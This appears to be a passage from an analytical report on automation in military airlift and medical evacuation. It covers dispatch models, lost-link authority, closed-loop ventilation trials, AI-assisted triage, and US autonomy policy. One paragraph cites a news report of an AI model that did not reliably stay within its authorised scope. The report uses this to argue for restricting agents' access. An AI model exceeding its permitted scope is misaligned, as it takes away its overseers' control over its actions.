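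Random disruptions also limit the value of a perfect plan. In the simulator they occur independently at a constant average rate, like the accidents in the earlier flight-safety calculation. If one occurs every 100 time units on average, the chance of having no disruptions is 61 percent for a plan lasting 50 units, but only 14 percent for one lasting 200. Some disruptions will affect routes that the plan doesn't use, but a long plan will probably need repair.

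The organisers supplied an exact solver as one of the baselines, but it could handle only simple scenarios with a single aircraft. According to Denofio's *AFRL Airlift Challenge tests AI-based logistics for future operations*, John Kolen, an independent researcher from Florida, won the first competition in 2023 ahead of a team from Raytheon Technologies. He won again in 2024.

In *Optimizing Dynamic Airlift Operations*, Kolen (2024) says he first tried to build intelligent solutions for the different parts of the problem. He soon found that points gained per second mattered more than a good result on any one scenario, and built a faster system for the second competition.

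The competition's rules help explain this. An entry had four hours to complete more than 400 scenarios, or less than 36 seconds for each, and it stopped early if it missed more than 30 percent of deliveries. The diverted C-130 has enough fuel to wait much longer for a plan, so a real operations centre might prefer software that takes five minutes to find a better one, or that gives a workable plan at once and keeps improving it.

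The Airlift Challenge is good evidence that fast, approximate methods can cope with disruptions that overwhelm a simple exact solver, but weaker evidence about real airlift. The entries competed only with each other, so the scores don't show whether any of them would beat an experienced planner. The simulator also has no crew duty limits, diplomatic clearances or patients. It was harder than reality in one respect, because it drew a new map for every scenario, which some participants complained about. Real airfields stay where they are, so software could learn the network over time.

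Planners also need to be able to correct the software when it lacks a fact. *Techniques for Effective Collaborative Automation for Air Mission Replanning* (Scott, Roth and colleagues, 2009) describes an approach in which the planner and the software share a view of the problem, and the planner can steer the search for a new plan instead of just accepting or rejecting the result. Payton, for example, could tell such a program that the fuel request is flexible and let it try again. A prototype can show whether planners understand the software's proposals and can correct them, but not whether real cargo would arrive sooner.

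### Which helicopter to send

The usual rule for medical evacuation is to send the closest available helicopter. This is easy to follow and gets help to the current patient as soon as possible, but it can make the next patient wait longer. *Optimal Dispatch in Emergency Service System via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a simulation of civilian ambulances in which sending the closest unit was not always best.

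Researchers model the problem as a Markov decision process, which represents a series of decisions whose results are uncertain. *A Review of Incident Prediction, Resource Allocation, and Dispatch Models* (2020) defines its parts. The system's state includes, for example, which helicopters are free and where they are. The dispatcher takes an action and receives a reward or penalty. The system then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the present state and the action, and the process repeats.

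The best action minimises the immediate cost plus the expected cost of everything that follows:

V(*s*) = min over *a* of [ *c*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) V(*s*′) ]

Here V(*s*) is the lowest expected cost from state *s* onwards, and *c*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate cost of action *a*. P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the chance that the action leads to state *s*′, and γ is a number slightly below one that gives later costs a little less weight. A dispatcher who always sends the closest helicopter in effect considers only the immediate cost.

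An invented example with two helicopters shows the difference. Each minute of delay carries a penalty of 0.1 for a routine patient and 1 for an urgent one. A routine call comes from a place 15 minutes from helicopter A and 30 from helicopter B. While the chosen helicopter is busy, an urgent call comes with probability *p* from a place 15 minutes from A and 50 from B.

- If A takes the routine call, the delay costs 15 × 0.1 = 1.5. B has to answer any urgent call, which adds 50*p*. The expected cost is 1.5 + 50*p*.
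- If B takes the routine call, the delay costs 30 × 0.1 = 3. A is free for any urgent call, which adds 15*p*. The expected cost is 3 + 15*p*.

The two are equal when 35*p* = 1.5, so B is the better choice once *p* exceeds about 4 percent.

This will look wrong to the routine patient, who can see a closer helicopter on the ground. If the chance of an urgent call is 5 percent, then over 20 such routine calls, routine patients wait 300 extra minutes in total, and on average one urgent patient gets help 35 minutes sooner. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much more a minute matters to an urgent patient than to a routine one, which the software can't calculate from flight times.

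| One urgent minute counts as much as | Send B once *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 2 routine minutes | 21% |
| 10 routine minutes (the example) | 4.3% |
| 50 routine minutes | 0.9% |

People still set these weights, and a change from 2 to 50 alters the decision far more than a small improvement in the software would. If a commander leaves the weights to the analysts who build the model, the analysts will be deciding how long some patients wait. It would be better for commanders and doctors to agree on the weights before the fighting starts and to see examples of how each choice would affect patients.

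The labels can be wrong as well. Suppose one in ten calls marked routine is really urgent. A minute's delay on a call with that label then counts for 0.19 on average instead of 0.1, and B is the better choice only once *p* exceeds about 8 percent. A dispatch model therefore needs to account for how often medical staff put patients in the wrong category.

The example covers only the next call. A full model has to include the calls after that, and the number of states grows very quickly. If a helicopter is either idle or busy with one of three kinds of patient in one of 12 zones, it has 37 possible conditions. Four helicopters have about 1.9 million combinations, and eight have about 3.5 trillion. Researchers therefore use approximate methods, which estimate the value of each state from simulated calls instead of calculating it exactly.

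In *Approximate dynamic programming for the aeromedical evacuation dispatching problem*, Robbins, Jenkins and colleagues (2020) compared their dispatching method with the rule of sending the closest helicopter. On two problems small enough to solve exactly, with six and 12 zones, their method scored within half a percent of the best possible result and beat the closest-helicopter rule by 9.6 and 9.2 percent. On a problem with 34 zones, it beat the rule by 12.4 percent. In *Approximate dynamic programming for military medical evacuation dispatching policies*, Jenkins, Robbins and Lunday (2021) tested two methods on 30 versions of an imagined war in southern Azerbaijan. One method clearly beat the closest-helicopter rule in 27 versions, and the other did so in 24.

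These results are consistent enough to suggest that armies could do better than always sending the closest helicopter. However, the percentages are improvements in the model's score, and a 12 percent better score does not mean 12 percent fewer deaths. The simulated calls also followed the pattern the researchers had assumed. In a real war the front may move in a day, and software that holds a helicopter back for urgent calls from a village that everyone has left would do worse than always sending the closest one.

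*Digital Simulations to Enhance Military Medical Evacuation Decision-Making* (Al-Husseini, 2025) reports that participants in a military course on medical evacuation regularly struggle with the same trade-off between fast evacuation and keeping an area covered, and proposes a wargame to help teach how to balance the two. Dispatchers who have practised holding a helicopter back should be better at judging when the software is right to recommend it.

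For island garrisons, planners may have to coordinate boats as well as helicopters. *Semi-Markovian Planning to Coordinate Aerial and Maritime Medical Evacuation Platforms* (2024) uses a version of the model in which the time between decisions can vary, which suits vehicles of very different speeds. Army helicopter crews in Hawaii trained for months to use watercraft as points for exchanging patients. According to the paper's acknowledgements, they did so "to great effect", which is encouraging but anecdotal.

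The method also applies to much larger movements of people. *Prioritizing emergency evacuations under compounding levels of uncertainty* (2022) uses Markov decision processes to explore how officials might have set priorities in the American-led evacuation from Afghanistan in 2021. The approach is meant to assist human decision-makers. In such an evacuation, the weights would help determine who gets a seat, so officials would have to defend them publicly, which they don't have to do for flight times.

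### What software may change on the diverted C-130

The C-130 an hour from its fogged-in island combines these problems. The operations centre has to find another airfield for the rations and decide whether to send the aircraft for the two wounded soldiers. Suppose the centre has good planning software, and that the aircraft can fly with or without pilots. A sensible division of authority might look like this:

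| Change | While the link works | If the aircraft has no crew and has lost its link |
|---|---|---|
| Sending new arrival times to people on the ground | Software alone | The centre's software estimates them from the aircraft's stored instructions |
| A short detour round a storm, in approved airspace and with fuel to spare | Software alone, unless someone vetoes it | Software alone, within limits set before take-off |
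| Another airfield for the same cargo | A person approves | Software picks from a list that a person approved |
| Making another unit's cargo late | The people who set the priorities approve | Not allowed |
| Landing at the unfamiliar strip | A commander accepts the risk | Only if a commander approved it before the link failed |
| Collecting the two soldiers | The centre orders it, after medical approval where the rules require it | Only if the centre had already ordered it and set conditions for going ahead alone |

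Any pilots aboard can still refuse a change they consider unsafe. The idea behind the table is that software may use the flight's own time and spare fuel, but a person should approve a change that delays someone else, adds a new danger or gives the flight a new purpose. Some cases will be hard to classify. For example, a 20-minute detour may look harmless but take the landing slot of an aircraft carrying patients, so the software has to check the effect on other flights before it acts alone.

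The NITMRE team's plan to explore AI agents makes this division more important, because an agent could make several of these changes in a row. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) described a general-purpose model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The centre should therefore deny an agent access to orders it may not issue, rather than rely on it to obey a written limit.

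Approval also takes time, and fuel limits how long the crew can wait for it. Suppose the C-130 took off with six hours' fuel for a three-hour flight to the island. Two hours out, it has four hours' fuel left. It needs two to get home and must keep 45 minutes in reserve. If it circles where it is, the centre has 75 minutes to decide before the aircraft must turn back. If it keeps flying towards the island, the centre has about 37 minutes, because every minute outbound adds another to the return. These figures ignore wind, and a closer airfield would allow more time.

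The software should show the duty officer that deadline and what the aircraft will do if nobody answers. Otherwise she will probably just approve a flashing request, when she could have used the 37 minutes to call the garrison and ask what it needs most.

### Authority for a lost link

An uncrewed aircraft that has lost contact with its supervisors, a state called lost link, can't request instructions, so someone has to delegate authority to it before take-off and update that authority during the flight. For the C-130, the instruction might be to circle for 30 minutes, then fly to the second-choice airfield if the last weather report is less than an hour old, and otherwise return home. The instruction should also include its expiry time and the name of the commander who approved it.

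Ben Van Roo, whose company Legion sells AI agents to the US military, told a conference panel that in about ten years forces would have to think about which policies to give agents for making decisions in degraded conditions (transcript in Air & Space Forces Association, *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, 2025). Uncrewed cargo aircraft would need such policies from their first flight into an area where an enemy can jam them.

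The simplest policy is for the aircraft to return to base whenever the link fails, so that the centre knows where to expect it. But an enemy who learned of this policy could stop every delivery to the island just by jamming the link. Jamming would be less useful if the aircraft could continue to an airfield that a commander had already approved. The commander would then have to accept that the aircraft might land there after conditions had changed, for example after enemy troops had reached the runway.

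A lost-link policy also has to change with the load. An order to return to base after losing the link is harmless while the C-130 carries pallets. Once it has picked up a bleeding soldier, the same order could take him past an airfield 40 minutes from a surgeon and on to a base three hours away. The centre should therefore send new lost-link instructions whenever it changes the flight's purpose, and the aircraft should not take off with casualties until it has confirmed the new instructions.

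If several aircraft lose their links at once, a policy that is sensible for one can work badly for all. Colonel Ryan Hayde, who commands an Air Force command-and-control wing, gave the same panel a scenario in which 50 aircraft return from a mission to find that the enemy has destroyed three bases' runways. He thinks sorting this out is rapidly becoming too much for people. If every uncrewed aircraft among them had orders to use the nearest open runway, most might head for the same one. Planners could avoid this by assigning each aircraft an alternative airfield before take-off, and no airfield more aircraft than it has space for.

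Fosnot reports that Air Mobility Command planners already use a modified wargame, Command Professional Edition, to compare ways of diverting aircraft. They could also use it to run a lost-link policy through hundreds of simulated jamming attacks and count how often the cargo arrived, how often the aircraft ran short of fuel and how often it landed somewhere the enemy had taken. The commander could then review these figures before approving the policy.

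## Medical care in flight and the choice of patients

Even if a good lost-link instruction sends an aircraft to the nearest surgeon, a bleeding soldier on board still has to survive the flight. Medics, nurses and doctors provide en-route care, the treatment a patient gets while being moved. Machines can now do part of this work, mainly adjusting oxygen, ventilators and fluids. Much of the rest needs somebody within reach of the patient, which limits which patients a force can sensibly put on an aircraft without medical staff.

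### What a medic does in flight

NATO's standard for air evacuation from forward areas, *AAMedP-1.5*, warns that patients will often board untreated or poorly stabilised. It therefore calls for crews who can give combat casualty care in flight whenever possible.

A medic flying with a soldier whose leg was injured by a mine first checks that his tourniquet still holds, because moving a litter can loosen it and a rise in blood pressure can restart the bleeding. If it has slipped, she tightens it or packs the wound. She also keeps his airway open. If he loses consciousness, his tongue, blood or vomit can block his throat within seconds, and she has to lift his jaw, suck out the fluid or insert a tube.

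If a ventilator is breathing for a patient, the medical attendant makes sure the tube stays in place and adjusts the oxygen and the size and rate of the breaths. The attendant also gives drugs for pain and watches their effects, since opioids can slow or stop breathing. On longer flights, a critical care team does the same work with more drugs and equipment.

A patient's decline is harder to notice in the air than in a hospital. A helicopter is too loud for the medic to listen with a stethoscope for air entering both lungs, and vibration can disrupt blood pressure cuff readings. The medic relies on sight, touch and a screen that shows the patient's heart rate, oxygen level and exhaled carbon dioxide. A soaked dressing, a swelling belly or a patient who no longer squeezes the medic's fingers may reveal more than the screen does.

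### Altitude, acceleration and cold

The cabin pressure of a large transport aircraft in cruise may equal the air pressure at 8,000 feet, about 565 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), compared with 760 mmHg at sea level. Water vapour in the lungs accounts for 47 mmHg at either pressure, which leaves 518 mmHg for the other gases in flight and 713 mmHg at sea level.

A patient who breathes 40 percent oxygen at sea level inhales it at a partial pressure of 0.40 × 713 = 285 mmHg. To get the same pressure at 8,000 feet, he needs 285 / 518, or 55 percent oxygen. If he already needs more than about 73 percent on the ground, even pure oxygen at 8,000 feet will not provide enough pressure, and the pilot has to keep the cabin at a lower altitude.

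Trapped gas also expands by about 38 percent (713 / 518). This endangers a patient with a collapsed lung, because the air between the lung and the chest wall can press on the heart and the good lung. A doctor can prevent this by putting a drain in the patient's chest before take-off. Small drones have no pressurised cabin, but they fly low. At 1,000 feet above the garrison, trapped gas would expand by only about 4 percent.

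If a patient lies with his head towards the nose of the aircraft, a take-off at 0.3 g shifts blood towards his feet and lowers the blood pressure in his brain by about 7 mmHg. A healthy person with a mean pressure of 90 mmHg would not notice, but a patient whose pressure has fallen to 50 mmHg from bleeding loses a seventh of it. Braking raises the pressure in the brain, which is bad for a patient whose brain is swollen.

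Cold slows clotting, so a chilled patient bleeds more. The air gets about 2°C colder with every 1,000 feet of altitude, and wind further chills anyone slung beneath a drone at 50 kilometres an hour, as the Ukrainian infantryman was. Cold also narrows the blood vessels in the fingers, where the oxygen sensor usually sits, so the sensor may lose its signal. An enclosed capsule keeps off the wind, but a casualty who has lost a lot of blood may still need heating, which uses battery power that the drone also needs to fly.

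The NATO research group on uncrewed evacuation meant its "safe ride standards" to set minimum conditions for such flights. To be usable, the standards have to limit cabin altitude, acceleration, vibration, noise and temperature. One set of limits will not suit every injury, because a climb that is harmless to a patient with a broken leg could kill one with an undrained collapsed lung. Medics need to know which limits apply to each casualty. Even a flight within those limits would not help a patient who was choking.

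### Automatic oxygen and ventilation

Controlling a patient's oxygen is the task machines do best. A closed-loop device measures something about the patient, compares it with a target, adjusts the treatment and measures again. A clinician might set a target oxygen saturation of 92 to 96 percent, and the device turns the oxygen up or down to keep the patient within that range. This is automation because a person has already chosen the goal.

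*Closed-loop oxygen control for critically ill patients* (Mól, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 21 studies with 1,577 participants and could pool the results of nine. Patients on automatic control spent about 25 percentage points more of their time in the target range than patients whose oxygen was adjusted by hand. On a four-hour flight, that would be about an extra hour. Time with too little oxygen fell by only one percentage point, or a little over two minutes in four hours, and the reviewers had low certainty in that figure.

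Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding too much oxygen. A crossover trial with 45 patients, *Closed-loop oxygen control improves oxygen therapy in acute hypoxemic respiratory failure patients*, supports this. Patients spent 96.5 percent of the time in their best range with automatic control and 89 percent without it, but the number of drops below 88 percent saturation did not differ significantly. Avoiding excess oxygen is still useful in a small aircraft because the cylinders last longer.

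The US Air Force has tested automated oxygen control on patients. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that a ventilator made 306 oxygen adjustments in 12 hours, while clinicians made ten. It changed the setting every two or three minutes on average, which no medic with another patient could do. But the number of adjustments measures only the ventilator's activity, and the laboratory's summary gives no figures for how the patients fared.

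A ventilator can also control breaths automatically. The best evidence is *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026), a randomised trial with 1,201 adults in seven Dutch and Swiss intensive care units. Over 28 days, patients on automatic ventilation had a median of 16.7 days alive and off the ventilator, compared with 16.3 for patients whose staff followed a protocol. The difference could easily be due to chance. Automatic ventilation stayed closer to recommended settings, but no fewer patients died.

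This result is disappointing for hospitals but more encouraging for evacuation, since a ventilator that does about as well as trained intensive care staff would be very useful on a flight with no staff. However, nurses and doctors were near both groups and could step in when a tube blocked or a patient fought the ventilator. *Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings*, a review of 51 randomised trials, found that the trials seldom reported adverse events, so it is hard to estimate how often an unattended patient would have needed rescue.

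The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared transport ventilators, but that clearance does not automatically extend to new software that controls them. For a hospital trial, the manufacturer ZOLL Medical added automatic oxygen control to a cleared model. AFRL's trial also took place under an exemption that lets researchers test an uncleared device on people. In January 2024, AFRL was evaluating its oxygen system for further development towards FDA clearance, while control of the whole ventilator was still a research project (AFRL, 2024). FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives manufacturers recommendations on design, animal studies and labelling, so they know what kind of evidence the agency wants.

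### Automatic treatment of bleeding

Treating blood loss is more difficult because the software has to choose between treatments. In *Autonomous precision resuscitation during ground and air transport* (2024), Pinsky, Gomez and colleagues anaesthetised 15 pigs, cut their livers and let them bleed until their mean blood pressure had stayed below 40 mmHg for most of five minutes. In 12 of the pigs, they packed the liver with surgical pads and closed the abdomen. Half an hour later, they switched on a system that controlled four pumps.

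The system first gave each pig 250 millilitres of whole blood and a dose of calcium, which helps blood to clot. It gave more blood if the pig's blood pressure was still below 60 mmHg or its heart rate was still above 110. It then worked in 15-minute cycles of five minutes to treat, five to wait and five to measure the effect.

The system gave each pig fluid according to how much its pulse pressure varied with each ventilator breath, since a large variation means more fluid will probably help the heart pump more. A pig with a variation below 10 percent got none, while one above 50 percent got 10 millilitres per kilogram, or about 310 millilitres for a pig of average weight. If its blood pressure stayed low after that, the system added noradrenaline, a drug that narrows blood vessels.

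All 12 pigs treated by the system survived the three-hour experiment, while two of the three untreated pigs died within an hour. But the untreated pigs also had no surgical packing, so the comparison doesn't show how much the software contributed and how much the surgeons did. The time taken to stabilise the pigs is a fairer measure. The system averaged about 45 minutes, similar to the time a senior critical care physician had taken with other pigs.

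Four of the 12 pigs travelled by helicopter, two of them after half an hour in an ambulance. The flights lasted between 12 and 36 minutes, and the safety officers aboard never had to intervene. Once stable, these four needed about four times as much noradrenaline as the pigs that stayed in the laboratory, and over five times as much fluid. Four animals are too few to show that the journey caused the difference, but designers who stock a drone based on laboratory results may pack too little of both.

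The most useful result for uncrewed flight came when a cable came loose and the software froze as the third pig was leaving the ambulance. The device had no alarm for this, so nobody noticed for ten minutes, and restarting took another 15 minutes after the repair. Meanwhile, the pump kept delivering noradrenaline at the old rate, and the pig's blood pressure rose above the target. The researchers have since added an alarm and a firmer connection. On a drone, the alarm would alert someone on the ground, but that person couldn't reconnect the cable.

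The system also needs skilled setup before departure. Someone has to put a catheter into an artery, connect the pumps and place the patient on a ventilator. The ventilator is needed because the measurement that guides the fluids is unreliable when patients breathe for themselves. Finger cuffs could replace the catheter, but they often lose the pulse when blood pressure is very low. The software treats only shock from blood loss or widened blood vessels. A soldier whose shock came from trapped air pressing on his heart would die if the software kept giving him fluid.

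### Remote advice and work that needs hands

A doctor on the ground can help as long as the link to the aircraft works. In the pig experiment, Pinsky and colleagues changed the rate of an anaesthetic pump from their laboratory while two of the animals were travelling. A similar connection could let a doctor notice that a patient is waking in pain and increase the dose. The doctor can also explain what to do to a medic, or even an uninjured soldier, on board, but if the patient is alone, the doctor can give only the treatment that the machines can carry out.

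| Task | What machines can do now | What still needs somebody there |
|---|---|---|
| Airway | Detect a problem from exhaled carbon dioxide | Lifting the jaw, suction, replacing a tube |
| Bleeding | Warm and pump blood and fluids | Tightening a tourniquet, packing a wound, changing an empty bag |
| Breathing | Adjust oxygen and ventilator settings | Connecting the ventilator, draining air from the chest |
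| Drugs | Run a pump at a chosen rate | Placing the line, treating a problem outside the program |
| Pain | Change a dose on a doctor's order | Splinting, moving a limb, calming a frightened patient |
| Noticing decline | Track pulse, blood pressure and oxygen | Finding a soaked dressing or a loose tube |

Medics can do some of the work listed in the last column before the aircraft leaves. They can place a chest drain, splint the leg and put on a second tourniquet. American medics have also taped a painkilling lozenge to a casualty's finger, so that if he becomes drowsy his hand falls and pulls the lozenge from his mouth.

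More treatment before take-off is not always safer. A medic could sedate a wounded soldier and connect him to a ventilator so that the software could manage his fluids. But he would depend on a tube that nobody could replace in flight, and if it came out he might die within minutes. If he is left awake, he can breathe and cough on his own, and can perhaps tighten his own tourniquet. For many casualties the simpler preparation is probably better, at least until the machines can deal with a disconnection automatically.

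### Comparing the flight with the wait

The NATO principle allows an uncrewed flight if it does not increase the risk to the casualty. To apply it, a medic needs three estimates: the chance *s* that he survives the wait, the chance *r* that the aircraft is lost with him aboard, and the chance *d* that he dies for lack of care on a flight that would otherwise arrive. He should fly if

(1 − *r*)(1 − *d*) > *s*.

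Suppose a critical casualty has a 50 percent chance of surviving a four-hour wait for a helicopter. If he goes by drone instead, he faces a 5 percent risk that the aircraft is lost and a 15 percent risk of dying from lack of care on the way. His chance of surviving the flight is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81 percent, so he should go by drone. A stable casualty has a 98 percent chance of surviving the same wait. He needs little care, so his risk of dying from lack of it on the drone is only 1 percent. His chance of surviving the flight is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 percent, so he should wait for the helicopter.

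The risk of loss affects the two decisions very differently:

| Risk that the drone is lost | Critical casualty survives the flight (50% if he waits) | Stable casualty survives the flight (98% if he waits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 98% |
| 5% | 81% | 94% |
| 20% | 68% | 79% |
| 40% | 51% | 59% |
| 50% | 43% | 50% |

The critical casualty is better off on the drone if the risk of loss is below about 41 percent. The stable casualty is better off waiting unless that risk is about 1 percent or less.

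It therefore takes far less evidence to justify flying the critical casualty. If a drone had completed six flights in a row under similar conditions, its operators could be 95 percent confident that the risk of loss was below 41 percent. They would need about 300 such flights to show that it was below 1 percent. The three documented Ukrainian evacuations are consistent with a risk as high as 63 percent, even if there were no unreported failures.

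Automatic treatment could improve the critical casualty's chance of survival more than a safer aircraft would. If a device halved his risk of dying from lack of care, his chance of surviving the drone flight would rise from 81 to 88 percent. Halving the risk of losing the aircraft would raise it only to 83 percent. The device would barely help the stable casualty, because nearly all of his risk comes from losing the aircraft.

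In the field, a medic may know none of these numbers well. She might put the critical casualty's chance of surviving the wait anywhere between 30 and 70 percent, the risk of losing the drone between 5 and 30 percent, and the risk of death from lack of care in flight between 10 and 40 percent. With the estimates most favourable to flying, he has an 86 percent chance of surviving on the drone and 30 percent on the ground. With the least favourable, he has 42 percent on the drone and 70 percent on the ground. The calculation can't settle the decision, but she can use it to see which estimate is worth checking by radio.

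Often that will be the length of the wait. If the critical casualty's risk of dying is the same in every hour, he has an 84 percent chance of surviving a one-hour wait, compared with 81 percent on the drone. The drone becomes the better choice only if the helicopter is more than about an hour and a quarter away. A medic with no medical data beyond a pulse could still make a good decision if the operations centre gave her an honest arrival time.

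### Who goes first

With several casualties and one place on the drone, somebody has to choose. Add a third man to the previous two, with a severe head injury:

| Casualty | Survives if he waits | Survives if he flies now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe head injury | 10% | 25% | +15 points |
| Critical bleeding | 50% | 81% | +31 points |
| Stable | 98% | 94% | −4 points |

Sending the bleeding man saves the most lives, with an average of 1.89 of the three patients surviving, compared with 1.73 if the man with the head injury goes. But a doctor who believes that the worst-off patient should go first would send the man with the head injury, and better data would not prove her wrong.

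DARPA set up a programme called In the Moment to study such choices. Its manager, Matt Turek, described difficult decisions as those that have no correct answer and on which trusted decision-makers disagree (DARPA, 2023). The programme therefore tried to make an algorithm choose as a particular trusted person would. Turek (2024) defines trust in this setting as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the algorithm.

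One way to do this is to describe the person's values to a language model. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote triage scenarios and labelled them with values that might guide a decision-maker, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert (the idea that blameless patients deserve priority). They then instructed several openly available models to favour one value or another.

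*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which a model chooses whether to treat a wounded thief or the less badly wounded person who tried to stop him first. The model initially chose the thief because his injuries were worse. When its instructions were changed to favour moral desert, it chose the other patient and cited his greater "moral merit", although neither patient's injuries had changed.

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports the programme's results with 64 American military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers measured four tendencies: favouring patients who were not to blame, favouring members of one's own unit, protecting oneself, and searching for more casualties instead of staying with the present ones. Participants then rated their trust in algorithms that resembled them to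 different degrees.

The software could be matched to people on all four tendencies, and participants trusted an algorithm more when its choices resembled their own. The correlation was weak, at about 0.22, so similarity accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust. When forced to choose between a matched and an unmatched algorithm, participants who delegated chose the matched one 85 percent of the time. Because both options were algorithms, this result does not show that medics would prefer an algorithm to another medic.

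These results measure agreement and trust rather than patient survival. If a medic favours his own unit, an algorithm that closely matches his decisions will favour it too. The First Geneva Convention permits only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so an army would have to exclude blame and unit membership from any ranking used for real patients, even if its medics instinctively consider them.

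The programme moved from medicine to cybersecurity in its second phase, which began in April 2025, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. Kitware, a software company that worked on the triage phase, also claims that its algorithms earned higher trust ratings than unmatched ones, which is consistent with the results from the 64 medical staff.

Experts sometimes disagree about facts, as when two doctors rank a patient differently because one suspects internal bleeding. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) suggests a way to distinguish factual disagreements from other kinds. The researchers asked language models separately for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and for a recommendation. They also told the models, in ordinary language, how much worse it was to miss an emergency than to refer someone unnecessarily.

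If missing an emergency is *k* times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the sensible rule is to refer a patient when the probability of an emergency exceeds 1 / (1 + *k*). The threshold is 10 percent when *k* is 9 and 2 percent when *k* is 49, so a soldier with a 5 percent chance of internal bleeding would be evacuated only under the second threshold. Doctors can check the 5 percent estimate against what happened to similar patients, but somebody has to choose *k*, and a program that only prints "evacuate" doesn't show which value was chosen.

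### Ranking patients when nobody qualified can be reached

The case for letting software rank patients is strongest when the medic is dead, the communications link is down and the drone can take only one of four wounded soldiers. An unwounded infantryman would otherwise have to choose. He may have had a few days of first-aid training, and one of the casualties may be his closest friend. He may pick whoever is screaming loudest, although a quiet casualty is often closer to death. Software can take him through the same questions for each casualty, combine the answers with the flight time and rank the casualties by a rule that doctors agreed on beforehand.

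However, the program would receive poor information. The infantryman has to count breaths, find wounds under clothing and judge whether someone is confused, possibly while under fire. If he misses a small hole in a casualty's back, the program will rank that man too low, and the infantryman may trust its neat list and not look again. A bad choice of *k* would also do more harm in software than if one doctor made it, because every unit using the program would repeat the mistake.

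Despite these weaknesses, a ranking is probably better than an untrained guess when the casualties' needs clearly differ, as when one man is bleeding heavily and another has a broken wrist. It is much less helpful when their needs are similar. If the program estimates that evacuation would improve one casualty's chances by 31 points and another's by 28, and each estimate could be wrong by 20 points, it should show them as equal. The infantryman could then choose on practical grounds, such as which of them he can carry to the drone.

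An army could check the program's predictions against records of past casualties before anyone relied on it. It could not be sure from those records whether the program's choices were right, since nobody knows how a soldier who was flown out would have done if he had waited.

The infantryman should be able to overrule the list, because he will be the first to see if a casualty stops breathing or refuses to go. He will sometimes use this to put his friend on the drone despite the ranking. But he is the one loading the drone, and a program that locked him out could keep it on the ground while he tried to change the list. Once the link returns, a doctor should take over the ranking and see the answers behind it, starting with those the infantryman was least sure of.

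## Law, command authority and responsibility

The First Geneva Convention allows one casualty to be treated before another only for urgent medical reasons, but it does not require a doctor to make the choice. An infantryman with room for one casualty on a drone can lawfully choose who goes, and perhaps a program can too. Much of the law that applies to air mobility similarly restricts decisions without specifying who or what must make them.

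Most rules that assign a decision to a person rank below treaties and statutes. A treaty or statute binds the whole country, whereas a directive or instruction binds a department or service, whose leaders can rewrite it or grant exceptions. Doctrine, including the Air Force note under which human judgement should increase with the harm an error would cause, guides commanders without binding them. Some decisions belong to a person only by custom, because until recently no transport aircraft could fly without one.

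### Directive 3000.09 and unarmed aircraft

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the best-known American rule on military autonomy. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The last five words limit the rule to attacks, so it does not cover routing a pallet or diverting a C-130 around fog. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, whether a crew flies them, an operator controls them remotely or they fly themselves. It therefore does not apply to an uncrewed cargo aircraft, tanker or ambulance that carries no weapons. The previous version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), excluded only "unarmed, unmanned platforms", so the exclusion of unarmed aircraft with crews is new. Any human veto over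 an unarmed, uncrewed C-130's route would have to come from another rule.

Even for weapons, the phrase is vague. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises the Pentagon for leaving it as ambiguous as it was in 2012. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on where and how the weapon is used. Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, wrote for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, that the phrase had become central to the American position at the UN.

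On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported. The deadline fell on 3 September, so a new version may have replaced the 2023 text. Gallego (2026), a US senator, questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and warned that the United States could lose basing and overflight rights after an accident with a hastily fielded weapon. Transports depend on those rights more than most aircraft do.

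Congress may also turn part of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a committee's draft of the annual defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The draft would also set up a central record of failures and near misses. Such a record would be just as useful for cargo drones, but the requirements for human judgement concern weapons and the use of force.

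### Cruise missiles on a C-17

The exclusion for unarmed aircraft was easy to apply to airlift while transports carried only people and cargo. *C-17s Will Soon Be Armed With Pallets of Cruise Missiles* (Cox, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Air Force leaders said they were close to launching cruise missiles from C-17s and other transports. The crew would release a container of missiles on a standard airdrop platform. After its parachute opened, the missiles would leave the container, start their engines, pull up and fly to their targets. General Wilsbach told mobility airmen that such weapons "blur the distinction" between their missions and those of the combat forces.

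A C-17 carrying these missiles is an armed platform, so the directive applies. It does not forbid flying the aircraft without a crew. How much extra approval is needed depends mainly on who selects the targets.

| How the attack works | Likely category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| An officer assigns the targets and a crew drops the pallet | Semi-autonomous | No |
| An officer assigns the targets; software flies the aircraft and times the drop | Semi-autonomous | No |
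| The missiles divide among themselves a list of targets that an officer selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The missiles search an area for any air-defence radar | Autonomous | Yes |

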